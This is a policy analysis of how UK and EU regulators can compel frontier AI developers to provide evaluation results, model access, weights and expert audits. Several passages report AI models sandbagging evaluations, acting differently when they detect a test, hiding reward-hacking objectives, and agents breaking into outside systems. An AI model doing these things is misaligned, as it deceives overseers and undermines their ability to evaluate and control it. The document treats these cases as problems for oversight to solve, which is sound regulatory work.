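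Article 67 lets the Commission seek information about suspected infringements through a simple request or a binding decision. In March 2024 it sent requests about the risks of generative AI to several large services, including Microsoft's Bing. In May it adopted a decision ordering Microsoft to hand over internal documents and data about Bing's generative features that the company had not supplied in response to the March request.

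The AI Act's equivalent is *Article 91*, under which the European Commission can request the documentation that a developer keeps under Articles 53 and 55, along with any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. A panel of independent scientists can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work.

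Annex XI to the AI Act requires developers to describe a model's architecture, training methods and main design choices. They must also document where the training data came from, how they filtered it, and how much computing power training used. For models with systemic risk, they must add their evaluation strategies and results, their adversarial testing, and the changes they made through fine-tuning and alignment. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, so they cannot answer a demand for results by saying they ran no tests.

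These powers have been enforceable since 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission asked, among other things, how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Ofcom would struggle to justify asking about theft, because the theft of a model need not lead to illegal content on a regulated service.

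### Training details

The same difference in purpose affects what each regulator can learn about training. The table shows how strong a case each regulator would have for demanding each kind of detail, assuming the model is already used in a service the regulator supervises.

| Training detail | Ofcom, section 100 | Commission, Digital Services Act | Commission, AI Act Article 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
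| Computing power | Weak, because it reveals little about illegal content | Weak, except as background to the system's design | Strong, because the developer must document it |
| Data sources and filtering | Strong for illegal material such as child abuse images, weaker for other data | Fairly strong if the data affects a risk the service must assess | Strong, because the developer must document both |
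| Post-training | Strong where it teaches the model to refuse illegal requests | Strong as part of the system's design and functioning | Strong, because the documentation covers fine-tuning and alignment |
| Checkpoints | Fairly strong for the version in the service, weak for others | Similar to Ofcom's position | Fairly strong, as additional information needed to assess compliance |

The computing power used to train a model matters in frontier oversight because it is a rough guide to the model's capability. An online safety regulator has much less use for this information. If ChatGPT Search returned instructions for making a weapon, Ofcom would need to know why the safeguards failed, and the amount of computing power used in training would do little to explain that.

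Checkpoints are copies of the weights that a developer saves during training. The developer may test one checkpoint and release another. For example, a company might test whether a checkpoint from March could help someone make biological weapons, train the model for another six weeks, and release the result in May. The March scores could then understate what the public model can do. An official can use a document request to obtain a dated list of checkpoints, the tests run on each and the changes made afterwards. Handing over a checkpoint itself would raise much more serious security problems than handing over this list.

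The official should ask for the rules behind the company's data filters and samples of what they removed, because a filter meant to catch dangerous biology papers may miss half of them. Ofcom could ask for an estimate of the miss rate and, if the company had none, order it to measure the rate. Ofcom would still have to connect the biology data to a duty under the Act, perhaps through the terrorism offences.

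### A sample request for dangerous-capability results

A vague demand for "all safety evaluations" would probably get only a summary. Suppose an official wants to know whether the model behind a search service could help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack. The notice would first state its purpose, such as deciding whether the provider has properly assessed the risk of terrorism content. It could then list specific requests for the company.

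1. List every evaluation of this ability since training began, including abandoned, repeated and unpublished ones. State who ran each test and when.
2. Identify the exact version or checkpoint tested, and describe any differences from the version now in the service.
3. State whether refusal training, input and output filters, and account monitoring were on or off for each result. Provide both sets of results where they exist.
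4. List the tools available to the model, such as web search or software for running code, and any limits on time, length or cost per attempt.
5. Describe the work done to draw out the model's full ability, including staff hours, prompting methods and further training. State whether scores were still rising when this work stopped.
6. Give the number of attempts and successes for each task, the rule for judging success, and the reason for excluding any attempt.
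7. Provide full transcripts of every success, and of 50 failures that Ofcom will select at random from a numbered list.
8. Provide the threshold for concern that the company set before testing, and the document in which it decided whether the model had crossed it.

The fifth item deals with a common weakness in these tests. A model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the testers gave it poor instructions and an hour to work, and the score will be the same either way. If the testers tried one prompt for an afternoon, the official should treat a low score as weak evidence of safety.

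Transcripts help to separate the two explanations. They might show that the model refused to try, that a software tool crashed, or that the model ran out of time when it was close to an answer. Ofcom should choose which failures to examine, because the company could pick unhelpful ones. It also needs a large enough sample. If a broken tool caused one failure in ten, a random sample of five would miss the problem 59% of the time, while a sample of 50 would miss it less than 1% of the time.

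The EU's Code of Practice already covers much of this list. Signatories of its safety and security chapter agree to report how they conducted and scored their evaluations and how they drew out the model's abilities. They must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and provide more if the AI Office asks. The AI Office would therefore need the example request mainly to fill gaps, while Ofcom would have to ask for everything on the list.

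### Why the number of attempts matters

If a developer reports that its model failed a task in all 20 attempts, the model may still be able to do it. A model with a true success rate of p has a (1 − p)^20 chance of failing 20 independent attempts in a row, and that chance is 5% when p is about 14%. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the result is therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%.

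| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest true success rate still compatible with the result | Chance of at least one success in 50 new attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The last column matters because a determined user can keep trying. Even after 300 failures, the true success rate could still be about 1%, and at that rate someone who tried 50 times would have a substantial chance of succeeding. For a task where one success could cause great harm, an official would want thousands of attempts or some other reason to believe the model lacks the ability.

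The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the test resembles real use. If every attempt used the same bad prompt, 3,000 failures would mostly show that the prompt was bad. Attempts at different tasks also cannot simply be added together. A developer that made 20 attempts at each of 15 tasks made 300 in total, but the upper limit for any single task is still about 14%.

Ofcom expects in most cases to ask for test results in a high-level, aggregate form, such as averages, percentages and totals, which can hide a dangerous ability. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at each of 50 hacking tasks and succeeds in 2% of attempts overall. It might have succeeded once at each of 20 tasks, or every time at one task and never at the rest. The average is the same, but in the second case the model can do one task reliably, and that task could be the most dangerous in the set.

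Ofcom's preference makes more sense for the tests it had in mind than for tests of AI models. When a social network tests its moderation system on real posts, detailed results may contain users' personal data, and Ofcom tries to collect as little of that as possible. Testing a model on invented tasks involves hardly any personal data. The guidance is also not binding, so Ofcom could ask for the results of each task and explain why. The stronger objection to collecting transcripts is that those of successful attempts may contain instructions for an attack, which Ofcom would then have to keep secure.

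Ofcom also undertakes not to order open-ended or continuous tests, and to limit their duration to what is necessary and proportionate. A limit on total duration need not do much harm. Running 300 three-hour attempts one after another would take more than five weeks, but a company with enough computing power could run them side by side in an afternoon. A short limit on each attempt is more harmful, because if a model is stopped after an hour, nobody can tell whether it would have succeeded after six. The official should therefore argue more about the time per attempt and the total cost than about how many days the test lasts.

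### What is already public in the United States

Some of this information may already be public. Under California's SB 53, large frontier developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

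New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now follows California's approach closely. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by requiring developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. That requirement would have covered most of the sample request.

System cards, the reports that accompany new models, often contain more than either law requires. SB 53 allows developers to put the required summaries in them. A good system card may describe individual evaluations, how the testers prompted the model, and how the new model compares with the last one. But the developer decides how much detail to include and can change the format from one model to the next.

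The public material is therefore most useful for drafting the notice. An official can go through a system card, mark each result that lacks a version number, a safeguard setting or a count of attempts, and ask for the missing details. This makes the demand narrower and easier to defend as proportionate. The five-year rule in SB 53 also helps, because a developer that has redacted a passage should still have the original.

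### Knowing what to ask for

This method arguably favours the company, because regulators have to describe the information they want, while the company knows which tests it ran and which results were worrying. eSafety asked its four companies good questions about error rates and found that most of the figures did not exist. With frontier models, an official might not have heard of the ability that should cause concern.

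The usual reply is that the law should require developers to keep standard documentation at all times. The regulator can then request it without knowing what it contains, as the Commission can under Article 91. The Digital Services Act similarly requires the largest services to keep the supporting documents for their risk assessments for at least three years. Standing duties also make it harder for a company to say that it never measured something.

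This is a good reply, but it depends on companies producing the required documents. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Euractiv reports that many had published only sketchy summaries or none. The Commission had to write to the developers that had not published one. A required file can also be complete but wrong. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which several civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and evaluation results.

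Even without standing duties, officials can partly overcome their ignorance. The first item in the sample request is a list of tests, so officials don't need to know about particular tests in advance. They can then request the important results in a second notice and ask for clarification of anything obscure. This takes longer than requesting a ready-made file and works only if the list is complete, but it is much better than guessing.

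Ofcom can start with the written records of risk assessments that providers of regulated services must already keep. Its *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026) reminds providers to submit these when asked. The record for a search service should explain how the provider judged the risk of illegal content, including any risk from the AI model it uses. But the Online Safety Act does not require the model's developer to record what the model can do outside that service.

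## Getting access to the model, its weights and its internals

Written test results describe what a model did under conditions its developer chose. To learn what it would do under other conditions, somebody has to run the model again and may have to alter it. British law mostly lets Ofcom watch the company do this, whereas the EU AI Act lets the Commission do it itself.

### What each level of access allows

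The simplest way for an evaluator to test whether a model could help someone break into a hospital's computer network is to open an account with the public product and ask. This tests the product as customers use it, with its filters and refusal training in place, so a refusal is weak evidence about the model's underlying ability. The company may also close the account if the evaluator keeps asking.

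Testing a version without safeguards gives a clearer result. The company turns off the filters or supplies a helpful-only model, so the evaluator can see roughly what a dishonest employee or someone who stole the model could get from it.

The evaluator may also be able to fine-tune the model, which means training a copy of it further on chosen examples. Training on a few solved hacking exercises might bring out a skill that ordinary prompts did not. The company can offer fine-tuning through an interface, so the evaluator can supply the examples without having access to the weights.

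An evaluator who can read the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while answering, can look for signs of deception that don't appear in the answer itself. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in those values. For example, researchers can train a probe on cases where a model gave false answers as instructed, then run it while the model answers the hacking questions. A probe can easily miss kinds of deception that weren't in its training examples.

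An evaluator who can also change the activations can test what causes a model to behave as it does. For example, they can find the pattern of activations that appears when the model treats a situation as a test, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves differently.

An evaluator who holds the weights can do all of this with any software, for as long as they have the computing power, and without the company watching. But few of these tests require holding the weights. A company can let outsiders fine-tune a model and read its activations while the weights stay on its own servers, so an official can ask for this access without asking for a copy of the weights.

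### What deeper access has revealed

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors should not rely on queries alone, because white-box access would let them mount stronger attacks, interpret a model's workings and fine-tune it to reveal hidden abilities. They also wanted auditors to see documents and training data, since access to the model alone would not explain how it came to behave as it did.

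*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), which Goyal and colleagues cite, tested part of this argument. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Of the four teams that investigated the model, only the one limited to querying it failed to find the objective. The result doesn't show how much access to the weights helped, because the other three teams also had the training data.

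Since then, the strongest argument for deeper access has been that models can often tell when someone is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models which came from tests and which from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

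Recognising a test matters mainly if it changes how the model behaves. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reports that misaligned behaviour became somewhat more common when its researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising a test. An outside tester with black-box access could have noticed the model remarking that it seemed to be in a test, but could not have run this experiment.

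Deeper access does not guarantee that a regulator could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, one team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed in certain conditions, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. Black-box methods failed on models that imitated a weaker model, and probes of the models' internals did better but still made mistakes. Further training was the most useful tool, because training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbagging models' full performance. However, it sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

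Fine-tuning a model may therefore be more useful to an official than having a copy of its weights. The official mainly wants to know what the model can do, and fine-tuning helps to show this even if nobody can establish why the model failed at first.

### Watching through a shared screen

Remote viewing is the British power that comes closest to live access. The company gets at least seven days' notice. Ofcom expects an ordinary video call will usually be enough, and it may record what it sees if necessary.

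Ofcom accepts in its guidance that, as a viewer, it will not be able to control the service directly or alter the service or the testing equipment. An Ofcom specialist who noticed something odd in a model's answer could only ask the company's engineer to try a different prompt. The official could therefore draft the notice to allow follow-up prompts, but only within a fixed period, because Ofcom has said it does not expect to order open-ended tests.

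A shared screen also does little to prove which model is running. A company could demonstrate a different checkpoint from the one its customers use, perhaps by mistake. Ofcom could ask the engineer to display a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes, and compare it with the hash of the deployed version. This would help, but the company would produce both hashes.

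Unlike Ofcom's other ways of watching a system, remote viewing does not require the company to have premises in the UK. If a developer runs its service entirely from California, Ofcom says remote viewing is likely to be the only way to watch a test live.

### Entering the premises

Ofcom's other powers of direct access are in Schedule 12 to the *Online Safety Act 2023*. They cover only premises in the UK, and Ofcom expects to use them rarely.

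To inspect premises without a warrant, Ofcom must give the occupier seven days' notice and must believe that the provider uses the premises in connection with its regulated service. Authorised people can then enter, examine documents and equipment, observe the service and question anyone present about it. They can also order a test in advance and watch the results on a device at the premises. The device must be in the UK, but the model can be hosted elsewhere, so Ofcom could watch staff in a London office run a model hosted in Oregon.

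The Schedule 12 audit takes longer to arrange, because Ofcom must give 28 days' notice. The audit can assess whether the provider is complying with its duties, how likely it is to breach them and how to reduce that risk. The audit notice can require the provider to show documents, demonstrate its algorithms, perform tests and provide copies of what the auditors have seen. The provider must also make willing staff available for interview.

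A warrant gives Ofcom the widest powers. A justice of the peace must be satisfied that there are reasonable grounds to suspect a breach and that the premises hold relevant evidence. One of several further conditions must also apply, for example that the company has already refused entry or that advance notice would defeat the purpose. Ofcom's staff can then search the premises, seize documents and equipment, and bring experts with their own equipment.

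Read literally, these rules oddly give Ofcom a stronger claim to take a model's weights than to ask the model a question. A warrant lets Ofcom demand information "stored in electronic form" that is accessible from the premises, in a form it can take away and read. Weights are stored numbers that a computer can easily print, so the wording seems to cover them. A model's answer to a new question does not exist until someone runs the model. The warrant lets Ofcom's people operate equipment to extract stored information, but does not clearly let them use it for new experiments.

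Ofcom could argue that it may require "any assistance" it reasonably needs, including an engineer's help in running the model. That argument is plausible, but a court might hesitate to treat a general duty to help as a power to conduct research. Ofcom would also have to explain why it needed the weights to investigate a breach of online safety duties. Access could be difficult in practice too, because a developer that guards its weights carefully will not make them accessible from every office.

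Ofcom could try to avoid the premises problem by demanding the weights in an ordinary information notice. Nothing in section 100 excludes weights, but the demand would have to be proportionate. If the company can run the necessary tests itself, a demand for its most valuable asset would probably not survive a challenge.

### Powers designed for feeds and filters

The British powers make more sense for the systems Parliament had in mind. Ofcom explains remote viewing by pointing to social media services' duties to reduce the risk of people encountering harmful material, including through the design of their algorithms. Mondaq's *Ofcom issues final guidance on information gathering powers under Online Safety Act* gives looking at what a platform recommends to children as a typical use.

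Ofcom can often find out how a system treats the kind of material on a service by watching the system work. It can have the company set up a test account for a 13-year-old, use it to spend time on videos about dieting, and count how many more the system recommends. It can also supply 1,000 posts and see which ones a moderation filter catches. The company can run both tests without changing the system.

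Overseeing frontier AI often involves finding out what a model could do after someone has changed its instructions, connected it to new tools or removed its safeguards. Evaluators may fail dozens of times before finding an approach that brings out an ability, using what they learn from each failure to choose the next attempt. They will not make that kind of discovery by watching a demonstration the company has rehearsed.

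### Databases and algorithms under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further than the British law. Under Article 72, as Prighter reproduces it, the Commission can order a very large platform or search engine to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, its databases and algorithms". The article does not limit this access to a particular building or to observation. In January 2025, the Commission asked X for access to some of its commercial APIs, which let other software exchange data with a service, so it could directly study moderation and how posts spread.

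Article 69 allows on-site inspections, in which officials can enter business premises, copy records and require explanations of the company's IT systems, algorithms and data handling. They can also seal rooms and records during the inspection. When the Commission consulted on its procedural rules, Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* noted that staff might have to explain facts or documents during an inspection and that companies could correct the answers afterwards.

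It is debatable whether "algorithms" includes a language model's weights. The Commission could argue that it does, because the weights determine how the model turns an input into an output, and the surrounding code would explain very little without them. A company could reply that access to an algorithm means enough access to understand how the service treats its users, which does not require a copy of the model. Either way, the Commission can use Article 72 only to monitor compliance with the Digital Services Act, so it could more easily justify examining how ChatGPT selects and presents search results than testing the same model's ability to sabotage research.

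### What Article 92 adds

Article 92 of the AI Act was written for models, and its purposes are much closer to frontier oversight. According to the European Commission's published text, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model after consulting a board of member state representatives. It can do this to check the developer's compliance if the documents it has obtained are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It may begin with a structured dialogue about the developer's internal tests and safeguards.

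The article mentions APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools", but doesn't define the last phrase. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, gives the detail. The draft covered source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*, and the final version still covers all three. The table compares Article 2 of the regulation with the older powers.

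| Type of access or condition | AI Act and Article 2 of the regulation | Digital Services Act, Articles 69 and 72 | UK Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries through an API | Named | Probably covered as access to algorithms | The company runs the queries, though Ofcom can use the public product |
| Source code | Named | Probably covered | Arguable, as information or documents |
| Weights | Named | Arguable | Arguable, but hard to justify as proportionate |
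| Hosting infrastructure | Named | IT systems, during an inspection | Equipment at UK premises used for the regulated service |
| Inspecting the system's state | Named | Arguable | Viewing what the company displays |
| Changing the system's state | Named | Doubtful | The company would have to make the change |
| The access that employees have | Named | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Switching off the company's logging | Named | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
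| Minimum speed and capacity | Named | Not mentioned | Ofcom can set the parameters of a test |

The Commission can specify how fast the connection must be and how much work it must handle. Without such requirements, an evaluator who needs 10,000 answers could face an interface that allows only 20 an hour, and the test would take 500 hours. Developers must also make sure that technical or other constraints do not materially impede the evaluation. This should prevent a company from granting access and then letting its own filters block every dangerous question.

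The reference to employees sets a benchmark: the Commission can ask for whatever access the company's own researchers have, even if its officials do not know what tools the developer has built for studying its models. The list is not exhaustive. It does not name fine-tuning, but access to the weights would allow it, as would employee-level access wherever staff can fine-tune the model.

Switching off logging stops the developer from reading the Commission's questions and training its next model on them, but logs also help the developer notice theft. The regulation allows the Commission to have logging disabled only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. A sensible order might stop the developer from recording the questions and answers but let it keep recording who connected and how much data left its systems.

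A developer might object that the regulation goes further than the Act allows. Article 92 mentions source code but not weights, and it authorises the Commission to set the "detailed arrangements" of an evaluation, which is a narrower task than creating new powers. But the wording favours the Commission, because the Act gives source code as one example of the appropriate means of access. The regulation also requires the access to suit the evaluation's objectives, so a demand for a full copy of the weights would be easier to challenge than a demand for secure access to them.

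### How the Commission has used its powers since August

The Commission has been able to enforce Article 92 since 2 August 2026, but there is no public sign that it has ordered access to a model. It has been preparing to test models, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support this work.

In public, the Commission has sounded willing to go further. After OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could evaluate models, require developers to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, also reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with it. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received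 one.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by October the Commission was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The case raised the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. If it does not, the Commission may be unable to use Article 92 for some of the models that most need an independent evaluation. In November, the Commission asked the two companies for more information, including about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The open letter that Uuk describes urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, with the Commission's information requests followed by evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

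The EU has obtained access to at least two frontier models by other means. By 10 September, its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that Anthropic granted access to Mythos 5 after negotiations with Brussels. The EU got that access three months after Anthropic had released the model to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). An Article 92 decision would have set a deadline, but the power was only five weeks old by then, and negotiating may have been quicker than preparing a legal case.

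The European Commission's AI Office is now considering longer and closer evaluations. Its *Call for participants* of 27 November invited proposals for a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded" evaluation, in which outsiders have employee-like access to a company's models, systems and staff for an extended period. One question for the workshop is whether such evaluations should include models that the company uses only internally.

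### Testing for a hidden ability

An example shows how much difference these powers make. Suppose a search service uses a new model that answers 24% of 200 questions about carrying out a chemical attack. The developer's previous model, which was weaker at almost everything else, answered 40%. The new model may have lost the knowledge because the developer filtered its training data. It may also be refusing in a way that looks like ignorance, or deliberately underperforming on the test, which is known as sandbagging.

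The last possibility has a precedent. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet arithmetic problems. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 34% when it had read that a high score would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic skills.

The official wants to repeat the test without cues that it is a test, then train a copy of the model on a few correct answers and test it again. The official also wants to give the same training to a comparison model that nobody suspects of sandbagging, to see how much any model would improve.

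In the UK, Ofcom could start with an information notice, since terrorism offences give it a purpose for issuing one. It could have the company repeat the questions in a more natural form while Ofcom watches remotely. Training a copy of the model is more contentious, and no court has decided whether Ofcom's powers cover it. The company might say that the altered copy is not part of the service, so Ofcom has no grounds for testing it. Ofcom could reply that the copy is only a way to learn about the model in the service, and that section 100 covers information the company can generate.

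Even if Ofcom won, the company's engineers would do the training. They might choose settings that barely changed the model, and the unchanged score would look like evidence of safety. Ofcom could dictate the settings, but the right ones vary between models and usually take trial and error to find. It could also demand the training logs and have an expert check them. If the developer only supplied the model to the search service, Ofcom might not be able to watch the training, because remote viewing extends to suppliers only if they count as ancillary services.

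In the EU, the AI Office could open an evaluation of systemic risk. The Commission's decision could require the developer to provide a version of the model without safeguards, let evaluators fine-tune a copy, and give them access to the model's activations, with enough capacity to ask each question 50times. The Commission's evaluators could change the training settings after a failed attempt without asking permission. They could also suppress patterns linked to recognising a test and see whether the model's score rose.

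Suppose the suspected model's score rises from 24% to 61% after training on a single worked answer, while the comparison model's rises from 24% to 31%. With 200 questions, chance could explain the seven-point rise but not plausibly the 37-point one. One example is also too little to teach the model that much chemistry, so it must have had most of the knowledge already.

This result would not show that the model had been sandbagging, because ordinary refusal training could also have lowered its first score. The difference may not matter for the regulator's immediate purpose, because either way the model contains the knowledge, the developer's published score was misleading, and anyone who could fine-tune the model could probably obtain the same answers.

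If neither model improved, the official should be more cautious, because the evaluators might have chosen a poor example or stopped too soon. The evaluators could try several methods on a model that researchers had trained to hide the same knowledge. If the methods worked on that model but failed on the suspected one, the low score would be more believable.

### Where to keep the weights

A regulator that can demand a model's weights still has to decide whether to ask for them. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes per parameter, take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Running the model is harder, because the weights alone would fill the memory of 15 Nvidia H200 chips, at 141 gigabytes each. The regulator would also need engineers who could make the developer's model work on unfamiliar equipment.

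The larger problem is that weights held by a regulator could be stolen. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) identifies 38 ways of attacking the systems that hold weights and advises companies to keep all copies on a small number of closely controlled systems. A regulator's copy would give attackers another target, and if several countries demanded copies, the model would be only as safe as the least secure copy.

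Public bodies are not obviously better at security than AI companies. Hackers had access to the UK Electoral Commission's servers, which held details of about 40 million voters, for more than a year from August 2021. The Information Commissioner's Office later reprimanded the Commission for failing to install security updates. A regulator could do much better by using a government facility built for classified work, but few content regulators have one.

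Testing on the company's premises avoids creating a second copy of the model. The main added risk is that a visiting evaluator, or someone who has compromised the evaluator's laptop, could steal material. The company can reduce that risk by supplying the computers and checking what leaves the room, but this makes it easier for the company to see the test questions and interfere with the test. A regulator may also struggle to keep specialists in San Francisco for months.

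A secured connection lets evaluators work from their own offices while the model stays where it is. It gives attackers another way in, but the company can limit how fast data leaves. Copying two terabytes would take about 23 days at one megabyte per second, and more than six years at ten kilobytes per second, which is still fast enough for reading text answers. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in 2025. Activations involve far more data than text, so evaluators would have to analyse them on the company's machines and take away only the results.

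| Arrangement | Main theft risk | Who controls the test |
|---|---|---|
| Copy held by the regulator | A second set of systems and staff to attack | The regulator |
| Testing on the company's premises | A visitor or the visitor's equipment | Shared, with the company able to observe |
| Secured connection | Stolen credentials or a flaw in the connection | Mostly the regulator, if the company cannot read the questions |

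For most purposes, the secured connection seems the best of the three. It lets the regulator fine-tune the model and study its internals without making another copy of the weights, and the Commission can set conditions on logging and speed to protect the test. A regulator would have good reason to take a copy if it had evidence that the company was showing it a different model or might destroy the original. Even then, it could ask the company to place a sealed copy with a trusted third party.

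### What governments obtain by agreement

The governments with the most experience of testing frontier models have mostly relied on developers' consent. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and has no statutory power to demand access to a model. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also works through voluntary agreements. In August 2024, under its earlier name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release.

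Both bodies have had more access than ordinary customers get. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that it gave the British institute helpful-only models, unreleased versions of its safeguards and the reasoning of its safety monitors. The institute used them to look for ways around the protections against biological misuse, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports. The US centre tested ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer, and found two new security flaws. An outsider who combined them with another attack could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

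Anthropic gave the two bodies similar access, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). They received unprotected versions of its models and the scores that its filters assigned to each request. One attack they found led Anthropic to redesign part of its safeguards. Neither company reported handing over the weights.

The depth of access under these agreements compares well with anything Ofcom could compel. The testers operate the model themselves, and can work on it before release without first connecting it to a regulated service. A company also has a reason to be candid with people who help it fix problems. But the company chooses which models to share and for how long. The British institute, for example, had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

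Ofcom could ask the institute for its findings from this work, or send the developer a notice requiring any report it had received. The notice would still need an online safety purpose. It might also make the next agreement harder to negotiate, because a developer would have reason to offer the institute less if it expected voluntary tests to be used as evidence in an enforcement case.

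## Using outside experts: skilled-person reports and independent audits

Testing a frontier model well requires specialists, and Ofcom accepts that it may not have the right ones in-house. Section 104 of the Online Safety Act lets it bring in an outside expert, called a skilled person, and make the company pay. The Digital Services Act instead requires the largest platforms to hire an auditor every year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Newer rules for AI models include elements of both systems.

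### When Ofcom can call for a report

Ofcom must consider the report necessary for a purpose the Act allows. Under section 104, *Reports by skilled persons*, the expert can help Ofcom identify and assess a provider's failure, or possible failure, to comply with a "relevant requirement". Ofcom can also use the expert to find out how likely a failure is and how to reduce the risk, but only if it thinks the provider may be at risk of not complying.

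Ofcom doesn't need strong evidence to require a skilled-person report, because a possible failure is enough. But the failure must concern one of the duties listed in section 104, such as those on risk assessment, illegal content, children's safety, complaints and record-keeping. None of these duties deals with what an AI model can do in general. An information notice is more flexible, because Ofcom can send one without suspecting a failure, while it is still deciding whether to use one of its online safety functions.

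The list does include the duties on transparency reports. If Ofcom doubted the figures in ChatGPT Search's first report, it could have an expert check them. eSafety had no such check when it published the AI companion companies' answers. But the expert could examine only the topics Ofcom had told the company to cover, and those concern content on the service.

Ofcom expects to use skilled persons less often than information notices, and mostly in serious or complex cases. Its guidance gives the example of a company that cannot supply the information Ofcom needs because it has not cooperated or because the subject is too technical.

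### Choosing, helping and paying the expert

Ofcom would usually talk to the company first. It can then appoint the skilled person itself or order the company to do so. If the company appoints the skilled person, Ofcom either names the person or approves a candidate the company proposes, and the company may consider cost when proposing one. Ofcom always decides what the report must cover.

The skilled person can be an individual, a firm or an organisation. Ofcom is likely to accept only someone who is independent of the provider or can show that no conflict of interest could arise. When a provider proposes a candidate, Ofcom will tell it what information to give about the candidate's expertise and qualifications. The guidance does not set a minimum gap between working for a provider and reporting on it, so Ofcom would have to judge whether, for example, a consultant who advised the provider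 last year is independent enough. Ofcom will typically ask for a draft of the report and may want regular updates.

The company pays the skilled person directly, and a court can enforce the debt. Ofcom therefore does not have to pay for an expensive technical study from its own budget, although it must still consider whether the cost is proportionate.

The duty to give the skilled person whatever assistance they reasonably require is surprisingly wide. It covers the provider, its current and former staff, and anyone who supplies or used to supply it with relevant services. It also covers "other providers of internet services", which, read literally, could include companies with no connection to the provider.

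This helps Ofcom in the case of the dating app that rents its model from a developer. Ofcom cannot audit the developer, but because the developer supplies a service to the app, it would have to help an expert investigating why the model wrote fraudulent messages. Ofcom's table of who must comply with each power lists only the regulated provider under section 104, but the Act covers more parties than that, and Ofcom's guidance states that the guidance is no substitute for the law.

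Section 104 may also be the best route in British law to hands-on access. Remote viewing only lets Ofcom watch the company operate its system. A skilled person could argue that they need an account with high usage limits, or a version of the model with its filters off, to prepare a reliable report. The company might reply that "assistance" means answering questions and finding documents. It might also argue that Ofcom was using section 104 to avoid the limits on remote viewing, since the High Court accepted in October that a public body cannot use a general power to get round a more specific one. The second argument looks weak because section 104 is itself a specific power with its own conditions. No court has decided how much access an expert can reasonably require.

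### Whether Ofcom has used the power

Ofcom has not announced a skilled person's report under the Online Safety Act, but in May 2026 it was still considering one. It had sent Meta, TikTok and YouTube detailed questions about how they keep harmful content away from children, and said it was exploring an "independent audit" by a "skilled expert" to verify their answers (Ofcom, 2026). Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up* (2026) interprets this as a reference to skilled persons' reports, and as a sign that Ofcom had become more willing to use its stronger powers.

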